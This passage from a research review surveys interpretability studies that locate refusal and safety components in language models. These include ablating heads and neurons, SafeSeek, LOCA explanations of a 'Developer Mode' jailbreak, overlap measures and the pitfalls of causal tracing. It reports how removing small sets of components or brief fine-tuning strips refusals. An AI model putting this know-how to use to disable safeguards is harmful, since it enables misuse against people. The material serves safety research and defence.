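They then silenced the highest-scoring heads for that request and had a safety classifier judge the reply. They tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 50 harmful requests. The share of harmful replies rose substantially when they silenced a moderate number of heads. In one example, Llama-3-8B gave a detailed harmful answer with 50 of its 1,024 heads silenced. Silencing about 200 heads made the models' replies very short or incoherent. Like SNIP, this score ignores sign, so a head that strongly reduces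 refusal ranks as high as one that increases it equally strongly.

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) searches for components directly instead of scoring them. It attaches an on-off switch to every attention head and neuron and uses gradient descent to learn which switches to turn off. Because a switch has no gradient, each one is controlled by a continuous number, which training adjusts as if the switch changed smoothly. The method searches simultaneously for a large network that no longer refuses but keeps its other abilities, and a small network that still refuses. It penalises overlap between the two networks and the size of the small one. A hundred example prompts were enough to train the switches.

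In Llama-3.1-8B, turning off 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 0.8% to 96.9%. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.7% to 64.2%. The ASR also rose from 7.9% to 81.5% on harmful tasks from a different benchmark, so the effect was not limited to requests like those used in the search. Qwen3-8B lost its refusals just as completely.

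| Study | Model | Parts removed or flattened | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat | Under 3% of weights | 0% | Over 90% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-chat | 1 head, chosen per request | 4% | 64% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Vicuna-7b | 1 head, chosen per request | 27% | 55% |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons | 0.8% | 96.9% |
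| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32% of neurons | 0.8% | 96.1% |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.89% of heads | 0.8% | 60.2% |

The studies used different requests and judges, so the rates are only roughly comparable. But there is good evidence that someone with access to a model's internals can remove most of its refusals by changing a small part of it. It's less clear that refusal happens only there. Yu and colleagues almost eliminated refusal in Llama-3.1-8B without changing any attention heads, while removing nearly 9% of the heads and no neurons was much less effective. The reported depths also differ. Zhao and colleagues' neurons are in the first several layers, the safety layers are in the middle, and Huang and colleagues' heads are mostly in the middle and upper layers.

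### Whether removing other parts would do the same

Damage of any kind might break refusal, so a natural control is to remove an equally large set of randomly chosen components, but few of these studies report doing this.

Zhou and colleagues ran a better test of single heads by flattening each of the 1,024 heads in turn. Flattening most of them had a negligible effect on the attack success rate. This is strong evidence that the few exceptions are unusual, at least in that model and for that kind of intervention.

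The results depended heavily on the kind of intervention. Zhou and colleagues also ran Sahara with an ablation that shrinks a head's output almost to nothing instead of flattening its attention. The ten top-ranked heads were then almost entirely different, and removing up to five of the selected heads raised the ASR by at most about two percentage points on average, compared with more than 60 for flattening. Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads work by picking out the important words in a request. But some of the lost refusals may come from an unusual signal rather than the absence of the normal one, because a flattened head still writes a blend of every token to the residual stream, and later layers would rarely receive such a blend in normal use. This might also help explain why Yu and colleagues, whose switches silence a head's output, had to remove so many heads.

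Wei and colleagues deleted random weights only as a comparison for deleting the weights that mattered *least* for safety. Deleting a random 10% of the weights pushed accuracy below 0.5 and noticeably weakened refusal, so general damage can make a model refuse less. They did not report the effect of deleting a random 3%. The main ablation results in Huang and colleagues' study and in SafeSeek also lack a comparison with a random set of equal size.

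A random set of components would also be too weak a control for SafeSeek. The search can choose any small set of components whose removal stops refusals and spares the other abilities, so its choice will naturally do this better than a random one. A fairer control would run the same search within a random portion of the network and check whether it still succeeded. In Wang and Veitch's comparison of this kind, random heads often did just as well.

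Another limitation is that the studies by Wei, Zhou, Huang and their colleagues all relied heavily on Llama-2-7B-chat, a model from 2023. Vicuna's smaller response suggests that the extreme concentration in single heads may be partly a feature of the Llama model. The concentration also seems to depend on training, because when Huang and colleagues retrained models while randomly switching heads off, they still refused after losing many more heads.

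### Needed for refusal

If a model stops refusing when it loses a component, the component was needed for refusal under those conditions. Researchers often also conclude that safety training put refusal in that component, that jailbreaks attack refusal there, or that protecting or strengthening the component would make the model safer, but each of these conclusions needs its own evidence.

Zhou and colleagues took the aligned Llama-2 model and replaced all its attention parameters with those of the base model, which had not been through safety training. The hybrid refused nearly as often as the aligned model, so most of what safety training changed was probably outside the attention blocks. Flattening certain attention heads still breaks refusal, probably because these heads had already learned during pretraining to pick up information that refusal depends on.

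Huang and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts lowered the combined refusal score of the eight most important heads in Llama-2. This is consistent with jailbreaks acting on those heads. But the score measures how strongly the heads push towards or against refusal, so one would expect it to fall whenever a jailbreak succeeds. An attack could also lower the score by changing something several layers earlier, with the heads only passing on that change.

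Wei and colleagues tried to preserve a model's safety by freezing weights during fine-tuning, with poor results. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 ordinary instructions raised its attack success rate to 94%. Freezing the 48% of weights with the highest safety scores made no difference, and freezing 67% lowered the rate only to 89%. Freezing helped more when they fine-tuned on just ten examples, with the highest level of freezing cutting the rate from 53% to 23%. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights. Yu and colleagues had more success in a milder test, in which they fine-tuned a model to be more helpful. The share of harmless replies to harmful requests fell from 95.0% to 89.3% with ordinary LoRA, but only to about 94% when they excluded their circuit from training.

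A part that refusal needs may not be enough to produce refusal by itself. Yu and colleagues tested this by running only the small network that the search had trained to refuse. In Llama-3.1-8B, it had 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons, and its ASR was zero. They take this to show that the circuit is complete. But a network without nearly all its heads and neurons may be unable to answer anything usefully, and a safety classifier would probably mark gibberish as safe. Yu and colleagues themselves attribute another low ASR in their study to the collapse of the model. A better test would check whether the small network still answers harmless questions. The small network also isn't the same set of parts as the one whose removal breaks refusal, since that set contains 3.03% of the heads.

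### Comparing a refused prompt with a jailbroken one

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, searched for the jailbreak itself. They studied an attack that, like the prefill attack, exploits a model's tendency to carry on with text that has already begun. The same harmful request gets a refusal in one format and an answer in the other, so the pair suits activation patching. They used a version called path patching, which copies one head's activation from one run into the other, and scored each head by

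$$\Delta = D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{refused}} \,\|\, P_{\text{jailbroken}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{refused}} \,\|\, P_{\text{patched}})$$

Each $P$ is the model's next-token distribution. The score is high when the patch brings a jailbroken run back towards refusal. But Deng and colleagues describe copying in the opposite direction, from the jailbroken run into the refused one. With that procedure, a head that did nothing would get the highest possible score, so either the formula or the description is probably wrong. This matters because the two directions test different things.

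In Llama-2-7B-chat, most attention heads had little effect, but a few in the middle and later layers had a large one. Deng and colleagues then silenced each of the top ten heads under the jailbreak. Silencing some of them, which they named safety heads, raised the attack success rate, while silencing others, which they named continuation heads, lowered it. They argue that the jailbreak works because the continuation heads outweigh the safety heads.

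Unlike most of the other studies, this one also tested whether strengthening the located parts helps. Multiplying the output of three safety heads by five cut the jailbreak's success rate on one set of requests from 58% to 16%. Doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 92%. Deng and colleagues also built a repair that boosts the influence of the safety heads and subtracts that of the continuation heads. It reduced the success rate on those requests from 58% to 10% in Llama-2 and from 68% to 7% in Qwen2.5-7B. The same repair applied to randomly chosen heads reduced it only to 53% and 67%. This is better evidence for a location than ablation alone, because it shows that the choice of heads matters for making jailbreaks less successful.

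The evidence covers only one kind of jailbreak in two models, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge. The continuation heads may also serve ordinary functions, as the attention that Kwon blocked seemed to.

Safety heads seem to help Llama-2 recognise harmful requests and help Qwen2.5 refuse them. To separate recognising harm from refusing, Deng and colleagues asked each model to judge whether requests were harmful, with the answers reversed so that the correct reply to a harmful request was an accepting one. Silencing the safety heads in Llama-2 cut the share of harmful requests it recognised from 89% to 51.5%. Silencing them in Qwen2.5 made no difference, but multiplying their output by five cut recognition from 97.1% to 44.6%, apparently because the model refused instead of giving a judgement.

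### Whether different jailbreaks fail at the same place

Most of the evidence suggests that jailbreaks don't all act on the same components, so a single repair may not stop most of them. The attacks that Chua and colleagues compared weakened different internal directions. Huang and colleagues found that different attacks weaken different heads, and one attack nearly bypassed one important head while increasing the score of another. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2025) reports a larger comparison of 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods. Probes trained on the model's hidden states predicted which attempts would succeed, but only for attacks from the same family as those they were trained on. The probes would probably transfer better if every jailbreak changed the hidden states in the same way.

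Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, therefore look for a separate explanation for each prompt. Their method, LOCA, takes a successful jailbreak and searches for the smallest change to the model's activations that would make the model refuse. It relies on sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers can often interpret a direction by looking at the text that activates it most, and they then call that direction a concept.

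LOCA first pairs each token of the jailbreak with a token of the refused plain request, stretching or shrinking the plain request to fit. For every token and concept at a chosen layer, it uses gradients to estimate how far the model's next-token prediction would move towards refusal if that concept's strength were copied from the plain request. It makes the single change that it estimates would move the prediction furthest, recalculates the estimates and repeats, up to 20 times.

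In Llama-3.1-8B, about six changes were enough on average. Gemma-3-27B needed about nine, and LOCA worked reliably only from the middle layers onwards. Two earlier methods usually failed even after 20 changes, which serves as a rough control because it shows that changing just any 20 plausible concepts is not enough. Kumar and Ahuja traced the difference to LOCA scoring each token separately instead of averaging over the prompt, and to it updating its estimates after every change, which matters when concepts interact.

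The LOCA paper counts a reply as a refusal if its first token matches that of the original refusal, and says that this shortcut sometimes fails. LOCA also picks changes one at a time, so it could miss a smaller set of changes.

In early layers of Llama, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's request. In middle layers, it increasingly changed punctuation and the formatting tokens after the request. So there isn't a single place where refusal can be restored, even within one model. Changing the request in early layers and changing the formatting tokens in middle layers may both work, perhaps because the formatting tokens have by then gathered information from the request.

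Kumar and Ahuja examine a role-play jailbreak that puts the model in a "Developer Mode" and asks about acquiring illegal firearms. In a middle layer, they restored refusal by strengthening a concept that responds to harmful requests and weakening one that responds to harmless requests for computer code. This suggests that the jailbreak worked partly by making the request look like a programming task. In an early layer, restoring refusal took five changes, and the last of them *strengthened* a concept associated with harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misread what that concept means. Without knowing what the five changes represent, it's hard to say what the jailbreak did in that layer.

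## Whether repeated searches find the same components

A second search may find different components if their ranking depends heavily on which harmful requests are used to score them. Li and colleagues could not identify safety layers in any of four models. They also ran each of several other published methods on ten sets of requests and compared the resulting safety regions.

One paper proposes three criteria for a safety region, inspired by research on editing facts. Reliability means that changing the region changes how safely the model behaves. Locality means that changing the region doesn't affect the model's other abilities. Convergent identifiability means that searches using different sets of harmful requests find the same region, even if each set covers a different kind of harm.

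Earlier studies had mostly tested reliability and locality. For example, Zhao and colleagues silenced about 0.5% of the neurons in Llama-2-7B-chat. The average attack success rate (ASR) rose from 4.2% to 87.2%, while the average score on two ability tests fell only from 36.5% to 34.8%. Silencing an equal number of random neurons raised the ASR only to 6.0%. This is good evidence that the chosen neurons matter, but a search using another set of requests might have chosen different ones.

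### How much the regions overlap

Li and colleagues measured overlap with intersection over union (IoU), the number of components that appear in every region divided by the number that appear in at least one:

$$\text{IoU}(S_1, \dots, S_{n}) = \frac{|S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_{n}|}{|S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_{n}|}$$

Identical regions have an IoU of 1. If no component appears in all of them, the IoU is 0.

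Li and colleagues tested the SNIP and Wanda scores for individual weights, Zhao and colleagues' neurons, the safety layers, and NLSR, which works on LoRA matrices. NLSR fine-tunes a model to refuse, exaggerates the resulting change, simplifies the matrices and keeps the 20% of entries with the largest values. Li and colleagues used ten datasets for each method, one from the method's inventors and nine sampled from a public collection of harmful questions. They also removed the components that ranked highest for ordinary instructions, as Wei and colleagues had done.

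| Method | Components | Ten-way IoU | After removing components for ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Safety neurons | Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | LoRA entries | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |
| Safety layers | Layers | No region identified | No region identified |

The ranges cover different models and, for SNIP and Wanda, different cut-offs. A looser cut-off gave more overlap. On Llama-2-7B-chat, for example, SNIP's IoU rose from 0.29 for the top 1% of weights to 0.42 for the top 9%.

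The search for safety layers has two stages, and only one replicated. In that stage, harmful and ordinary prompts began to separate at about the same depth as in the original paper with all ten datasets. The other stage sets exact boundaries by counting refusals of harmless questions. The original code for counting refusals was not available, so Li and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge. It agreed closely with a human rater, but they could not reproduce the published counts. When they repeated the search with two other sets of questions, the peaks that should mark the upper boundary fell at different layers, which in Llama 2 were 16, 20, 24 and 29.

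Different methods also find safety components in different places. Zhao and colleagues found 77% of Llama 2's safety neurons in the attention blocks, and silencing those in the first ten layers almost completely broke refusal. In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues found many of the critical weights in the MLP blocks of the middle layers and in the value matrices, which determine what information an attention head passes on.

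### How to read a low overlap

Li and colleagues call these overlaps low to moderate and conclude that current methods do not find a stable region. But ten-way IoU is a harsh measure, as a simple calculation that is not in their paper can show. Suppose ten regions of equal size share 80% of their components, and the other 20% of each region appears in no other. Taking the size of one region as 1, the IoU for all ten regions and for any two of them is

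$$\text{IoU}_{10} = \frac{0.8}{0.8 + 10 \times 0.2} \approx 0.29, \qquad \text{IoU}_{2} = \frac{0.8}{0.8 + 2 \times 0.2} \approx 0.67$$

So the IoU of 0.29 for SNIP's top 1% of weights is compatible with a common core that makes up 80% of each region, but also with a much smaller core. If every weight outside the core appeared in nine of the ten regions, the same IoU would mean the core made up only 31% of each region.

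The IoU can also keep falling as datasets are added, even if the core never shrinks. In the example, it is 0.44 with five datasets, 0.29 with ten and 0.17 with twenty. The core's size as a share of one region would be more informative.

Li and colleagues computed the IoU of Llama-3-8B's safety neurons as they added datasets one at a time, after removing neurons that also served ordinary tasks. Adding the last dataset lowered the IoU by 3.3% when it came from the same collection as most of the others, and by 23.7% when it was the one Zhao and colleagues had used. Both orders end at the same IoU of 0.19 for all ten datasets, so the nine from a single collection must have had an IoU of about 0.25. The source of the requests clearly matters, but most of the shortfall from 1 was already present among those nine datasets.

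Ten random regions, each containing 20% of the entries in a matrix, would have an expected IoU of about one in nine million, so even NLSR's worst result, 0.01 on Mistral-7B, is far above chance. The low figure may also be partly due to LoRA, which represents a change in the weights as the product of two matrices. Many different pairs of matrices have the same product, so two training runs could change the model in the same way while putting the largest entries in different places.

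Overlap above chance is too easy a standard, though, because some overlap is built into the scores. SNIP and Wanda both use the size of the weight as a factor, and that is the same for every dataset. Wanda's only other factor is the overall size of the activations passing through the weight, which may vary little between sets of refusals. This probably helps explain why its regions overlap so much. A method that ranked weights by size alone would find the same region every time without locating anything to do with safety.

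A region that repeated searches find can still be a poor place to edit. Wei and colleagues found that deleting the weights with the highest safety scores damaged almost everything the model did, so finding the same weights again with more datasets would not be a reason to edit them.

### Different harms and different languages

Li and colleagues also built datasets that each covered one kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, and used five for SNIP and Wanda and twelve for the safety neurons. With SNIP and Wanda, datasets closer in meaning tended to give more similar regions, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. The correlations for the safety neurons were only 0.12 to 0.28. The SNIP and Wanda results come from just ten pairs of datasets, and those for SNIP on Llama-2-7B-chat were not statistically significant. If the pattern is real, a region found with requests about drugs could miss weights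 that matter for refusing to help with cybercrime.

Evidence from different languages conflicts. Zhao and colleagues searched for safety neurons in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese. Typically, less than 30% of the safety neurons in one language were also safety neurons in another, and they concluded that each language has its own.

In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024), Poppi, Yong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful examples in one language, which made the models answer harmful requests in other languages too. They then scored each weight by multiplying its change during fine-tuning by its gradient on harmful examples, and selected the top 20%. The sets selected for different languages shared 50% to 99% of their weights.

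Some of that agreement comes from the method. Poppi and colleagues compared languages within a single fine-tuned model, so the change in each weight was the same for every language and only the gradient varied. But they also computed a region from harmless instructions, which benefited from the same shared weight changes and still had only 36% to 53% of its weights in common with the regions from harmful instructions. The extra overlap between languages is therefore real, although it is modest for some languages in Llama. The studies also differ greatly in how much of the network they select. Zhao and colleagues kept less than 1% of the parameters, and two languages could plausibly share a broad set of components but differ in the few neurons that scored highest.

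Other results fall between these. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports that, in models that handle both images and text, French, Spanish and German shared about 55% to 60% of their safety neurons, while Chinese shared about 30% to 40% with European languages. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports that the overlap also depends on layer depth. The IoU between languages was below 0.1 in the early layers of every model tested and rose sharply in the middle layers.

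Counting shared components can also understate their importance. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) reports that silencing only the safety neurons that less widely used languages shared with English weakened refusals disproportionately, even though these were a minority of each language's safety neurons. IoU gives every component equal weight, so it would miss a small shared group that produces most of the safety behavior.

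### Whether safety can be separated from general ability

The IoU fell for every method when Li and colleagues removed components that also ranked highly for ordinary tasks. In the example with the 80% core, if half of the core also serves ordinary tasks and the components outside the core do not, removing that half lowers the ten-way IoU from 0.29 to 0.17. For SNIP on Llama-2-7B-chat, the IoU actually fell from 0.29 to 0.18. Much of the overlap between searches was therefore probably general machinery that a model needs in order to understand a harmful request before it can refuse it.

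Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a separation in directions of change instead of individual components. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and took the main directions of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. Then they fine-tuned the aligned model and split the new change in weights, $\Delta$, into a part inside this subspace and a part outside it:

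$$\Delta_{\text{inside}} = U_k U_k^{\top} \Delta, \qquad \Delta_{\text{outside}} = \Delta - U_k U_k^{\top} \Delta$$

The columns of $U_k$ are the top $k$ directions. Keeping only the part of each training update that lies within these directions, rather than a random part of similar size, increased both the improvement in maths from training on maths problems and the harmfulness from training on harmful replies. Directions specific to safety should matter more for harmful training than for useful training, so Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are simply directions in which changes have large effects.

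They also trained models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the change that lay inside the subspace, as a repair method might. Harmfulness fell no faster than when they removed a random part, and the models lost more of their maths ability than with random removal. The results were similar when they derived the subspace from training on safe replies alone.

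These experiments are good evidence against repairs that filter out a few dominant directions of weight change, but weaker evidence that safety can't be separated at all. Zhao and colleagues silenced neurons that had a large effect on refusal and little effect on two ability tests, and such a small set might barely affect the main directions of a weight matrix. Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and helpful prompts activate overlapping subspaces, but a comparison of subspaces with many dimensions could easily miss the single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues erased.

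Entanglement may also vary within a network. Wei and colleagues compared the top 5% of weights for refusals with the top 5% for ordinary answers and found less overlap in MLP blocks than in attention blocks.

### Whether freezing a region preserves safety

*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cites some work finding that freezing a safety region during fine-tuning helps and some finding that it doesn't. The experiments differ in what they protected and what they trained the model to do.

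Wei and colleagues found that freezing a model's safety weights did little to protect it when they fine-tuned it on 100 ordinary instructions, and they suggested that training had bypassed the frozen weights. Poppi and colleagues tested this explanation with harmful training examples. They froze the safety weights they had located, fine-tuned the model again and searched for the weights now responsible. The new region had no overlap with the old one, but this was guaranteed, because a frozen weight doesn't change and so gets a score of zero. They also copied only the new region's weights into the original Qwen-2 model, which was a more informative test. Harmful replies to English requests rose from 0% to 30.5%, compared with 31.7% for the original region. Training can therefore break refusal about as well through a second set of weights as through the first.

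*Safety Layers* reported that freezing a continuous block of middle layers while training the rest preserved safety. Li and colleagues' difficulty in finding exact boundaries doesn't necessarily contradict this, since freezing a broad block might work even if its edges are a few layers off. Yu and colleagues found a smaller benefit from leaving their circuit out of LoRA training, in a test where ordinary fine-tuning did little damage.

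Li and colleagues also cite Zhao and colleagues as evidence that freezing works, but the main experiment in that paper tested extra safety training instead. Before the later fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues gave this training only to safety neurons that did not also serve general tasks. They then fine-tuned the models on maths problems in the usual way, which raised the ASR of Llama-2-7B-chat from 0% to 26%, compared with 41% without the extra training. The ASR of Mistral-7B rose from 36% to 41%, compared with 79% without it. Training all the safety neurons helped much less, which suggests that leaving out those shared with general tasks was useful. Zhao and colleagues say they could not prevent the damage completely because too few safety neurons were free of other functions.

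*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) argues that freezing, even when it works, also limits how well a model can adapt to its new task. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) proposes freezing the original safety neurons and gradually removing them during fine-tuning, so that new ones form elsewhere.

The low overlaps suggest that one dataset won't give a developer a complete list of components to freeze. Poppi and colleagues' result suggests that even a perfectly stable list wouldn't be enough.

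Strengthening refusal may require less agreement between searches, because more than one set of components could be useful. Zhao and colleagues trained only the safety neurons of Llama-3-8B on 50 examples of refusals, and the average attack success rate across plain requests and three kinds of jailbreak fell from 65.5% to 2.0%. The ten-way IoU for safety neurons in that model was only 0.58. Their main comparison was with a different repair method, not with training an equal number of random neurons, so it's unclear how much the choice of neurons contributed.

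## What causal tracing measures and where it misleads

Searches for safety components can produce different results because they use different harmful requests, but the tools used to locate them also introduce errors. Patching, which includes causal tracing, is among the most trusted of these tools because it changes the network instead of only observing it. A toy model is enough to show how patching results can mislead.

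Suppose that a model's refusal depends on two attention heads. Both output 1 on a plain harmful prompt and 0 on a jailbreak, and the model refuses when a score $R$ reaches 1. Let $R$ be either the larger or the smaller of the two outputs:

$$R_{\text{larger}} = \max(h_1, h_2), \qquad R_{\text{smaller}} = \min(h_1, h_2)$$

| Experiment | $R$ if it is the larger output | $R$ if it is the smaller output |
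|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, no change | 1 | 1 |
| Plain prompt, one head removed | 1 | 0 |
| Jailbreak, no change | 0 | 0 |
| Jailbreak, one head restored | 1 | 0 |
| Jailbreak, both heads restored | 1 | 1 |
| Jailbreak, 1 added to $R$ downstream | 1 | 1 |

If $R$ is the larger of the two heads' outputs, removing one head changes nothing, while restoring one repairs everything. A researcher who only removed heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters, and one who only restored them would conclude that either head alone is a full explanation. If $R$ is the smaller output, removing one head has the full effect and restoring one has none.

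In both cases, adding a constant downstream restores refusal without changing either head. This would be a poor repair, because the model would also refuse harmless requests. A later component that added 1 only when a request was harmful would avoid that problem, but no patching experiment on the two heads would reveal this repair.

### Breaking a component and restoring it

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues measured how far the two kinds of experiment disagree in real models in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026). They broke each attention head by copying its activation from the corrupted run into the clean one, and restored it by copying in the other direction. The difference between the two effects is the head's interaction with the rest of the network:

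$$\text{interaction} = \text{breaking effect} - \text{restoring effect}$$

In the toy model, the interaction is $0 - 1 = -1$ if $R$ is the larger output and $1 - 0 = 1$ if $R$ is the smaller. If $R$ were the average of the two outputs, both effects would be 0.5 and the interaction would be zero.

Much of the evidence comes from a name task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Earlier researchers traced this ability to a circuit of 26 heads. Some of these heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output, and others detect which name appears twice.

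When the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, the rankings of heads by breaking and by restoring had a correlation of 0.92. When it replaced them with three different names, the correlation fell to 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was only 0.15. On a grammar task where the prompts differed by one singular or plural word, it was 0.996. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain the pattern with an upper limit on the size of the interaction:

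$$|\text{interaction}| \le \lVert \delta_{\text{head}} \rVert \times \lVert \delta_{\text{rest}} \rVert \times \text{maximum curvature}$$

The first term is how far the prompt change moves the head's output, and the second is how far it moves the signals that bypass the head. The third is how sharply the later layers' response curves. A jailbreak usually differs from the plain request by much more than one word, so the two rankings could differ greatly for refusal, but this study did not test that.

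Each ranking missed important heads on the name task. One name mover ranked 1st by restoring effect (2.58) but 12th by breaking effect (0.29). Ranking by restoring left out eight of the nine heads that help detect the repeated name, because restoring them does little while the heads that depend on them are still corrupted.

The effects of single heads also don't add up. Breaking all 26 heads of the circuit lowered the model's preference for the right name by 4.75 (in logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities), but breaking all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped the model when the circuit was intact and pushed it towards the wrong name when the circuit was broken. A list of the highest-scoring heads may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of editing them together.

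In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) suggest running both kinds of search and combining the results. They proved for simple circuits that the breaking search can miss interchangeable components, as in the first toy circuit, and that the restoring search can miss components that only work together, as in the second. In GPT-2 small, removing one connection that only the restoring search had found made little difference, as expected if another connection could do the same job.

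Interchangeable components may also explain some of the low overlap between safety regions, since a search for the smallest sufficient set can keep one and drop the other more or less at random. Chen and colleagues repeated their searches with 30 random seeds, using several methods, one of which learns on-off switches much as SafeSeek does. With that method, pairs of circuits with 1,000 connections differed in about 90 more places on average when the search used breaking alone than when it used both kinds of search.

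### Backups that appear only after damage

If $R$ is the larger output, each head in the toy model is a perfect backup for the other. The name task has a real but imperfect example. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (*Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026) removed the three name movers, the model's preference for the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The contribution of eight backup heads roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

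To find backups, Gong and colleagues first remove a set of main components $S$, then measure how much more each remaining component $u$ matters:

$$\text{score}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ after } S - \text{effect of removing } u \text{ alone}$$

In the first toy circuit, the second head scores $1 - 0 = 1$ once the first is removed. On the name task, a randomly chosen backup head had a 94% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen non-backup head. With the best method that examined only the undamaged model, the chance was 67%.

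Any damage to the model might make some heads matter more, so they also tried removing heads other than the name movers. From 5,000 random sets of three, they picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in how far their removal shifted the model's output. Removing these sets gave a figure of 40%, no better than chance. In another test, they removed the name movers and held the eight top-scoring heads at their normal outputs so that those heads could not compensate. The preference for the right name fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held eight random heads instead.

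The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. In 12 tests on four kinds of mechanism, the score's correlation with directly measured compensation was positive 11 times but averaged 0.12. Self-repair may also depend on how researchers remove a component. Gong and colleagues set heads to zero, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues copied in activations from another prompt. With the second method, three of the four backup heads that most resembled name movers didn't become more important.

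No one in these studies looked for backups to refusal. But if refusal has them, a defence that protects only the heads with large effects would leave the backups exposed.

### The comparison prompt, the score and the window

Causal tracing in its original form corrupts the prompt with random noise. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping the subject for a similar one on GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. Noise produced a clear peak in the MLP blocks around layer 16. Swapping subjects produced a peak two to five times lower that hardly stood out. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swapping gave the sharper peak, so noise doesn't always exaggerate.

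The choice of score also affects which components are identified. If the corruption has already pushed the probability of the right answer close to zero, no component can lower it much further, but the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers can still fall. On the name task with swapped names, scoring by logit difference identified both of the heads known to favour the wrong name, while scoring by probability identified only one. Studies of refusal have scored changes in the whole next-token distribution, matches to the first token of a refusal, or movement along a refusal direction, so their rankings could differ because of the score alone.

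The number of layers restored together also affects the result. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring neighbouring layers together gives a more pronounced peak than restoring each one separately and adding up the effects. The second toy circuit is an extreme case because restoring either head alone recovers nothing, so the sum is zero, but restoring both recovers everything. A high peak from a window of five layers therefore doesn't mean an edit to the middle layer alone would have a large effect.

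Patching can reveal only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that distinguish the two people, but not ones that detect that the answer should be a country. On the name task, one head had the second-largest breaking effect when the corrupted prompt contained three new names. It dropped out of the top 26 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, because both prompts then contained a repeated name.

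Comparing a plain request with a role-play version of it has the same limits. The comparison can single out components that respond to the role play or the length of the prompt, and it will miss components that refusal depends on but that are equally active on both prompts.

### Activations the model would never produce

Setting an activation to zero, or to its average, can put the network in a state that no prompt would produce. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites this as a reason to replace the activation with one from another real input. Adding random noise to the prompt can cause a similar problem. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments with noise, a first-layer head that normally helps with the name task seemed to harm it. They suspect the noise disrupted the head itself, since the head reads the noisy tokens almost directly.

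Copying real activations only reduces the problem. Restoring one head in the toy model makes the outputs 1 and 0, a combination that neither prompt produces. Both versions of the model behave identically on the two actual prompts and differ only on this artificial combination. This isn't necessarily a flaw if the aim is to repair the model, because an edit can also create new combinations. But it means an experiment can show how a network responds to interference without showing how it normally works.

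Patches along a single direction can mislead in another way. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described what they called an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* A simplified version needs only an activation with two numbers. The first is 1 on a refused prompt and 0 on a jailbreak, but no later component reads it. The second is 0 on both prompts, but later components would refuse if it rose. Now patch along the diagonal direction, which mixes the two equally:

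$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1), \qquad (0, 0) + \left[(1, 0) \cdot v\right] v = (0.5,\ 0.5)$$

The patch raises the second number to 0.5 and pushes the model towards refusal through a pathway that was inactive on both prompts. Copying the whole activation would give (1, 0) and have no effect, so comparing the two patches reveals the problem in this example.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the formal definition of an illusion. They attribute the cases seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. Even so, a dormant pathway could help steer a model but would be a misleading explanation of why a jailbreak worked.

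### When gradient estimates are wrong

Attribution patching estimates the effect of each patch from a gradient, which adds another source of error. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared its estimates with actual patching in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error varied across the combinations from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects.

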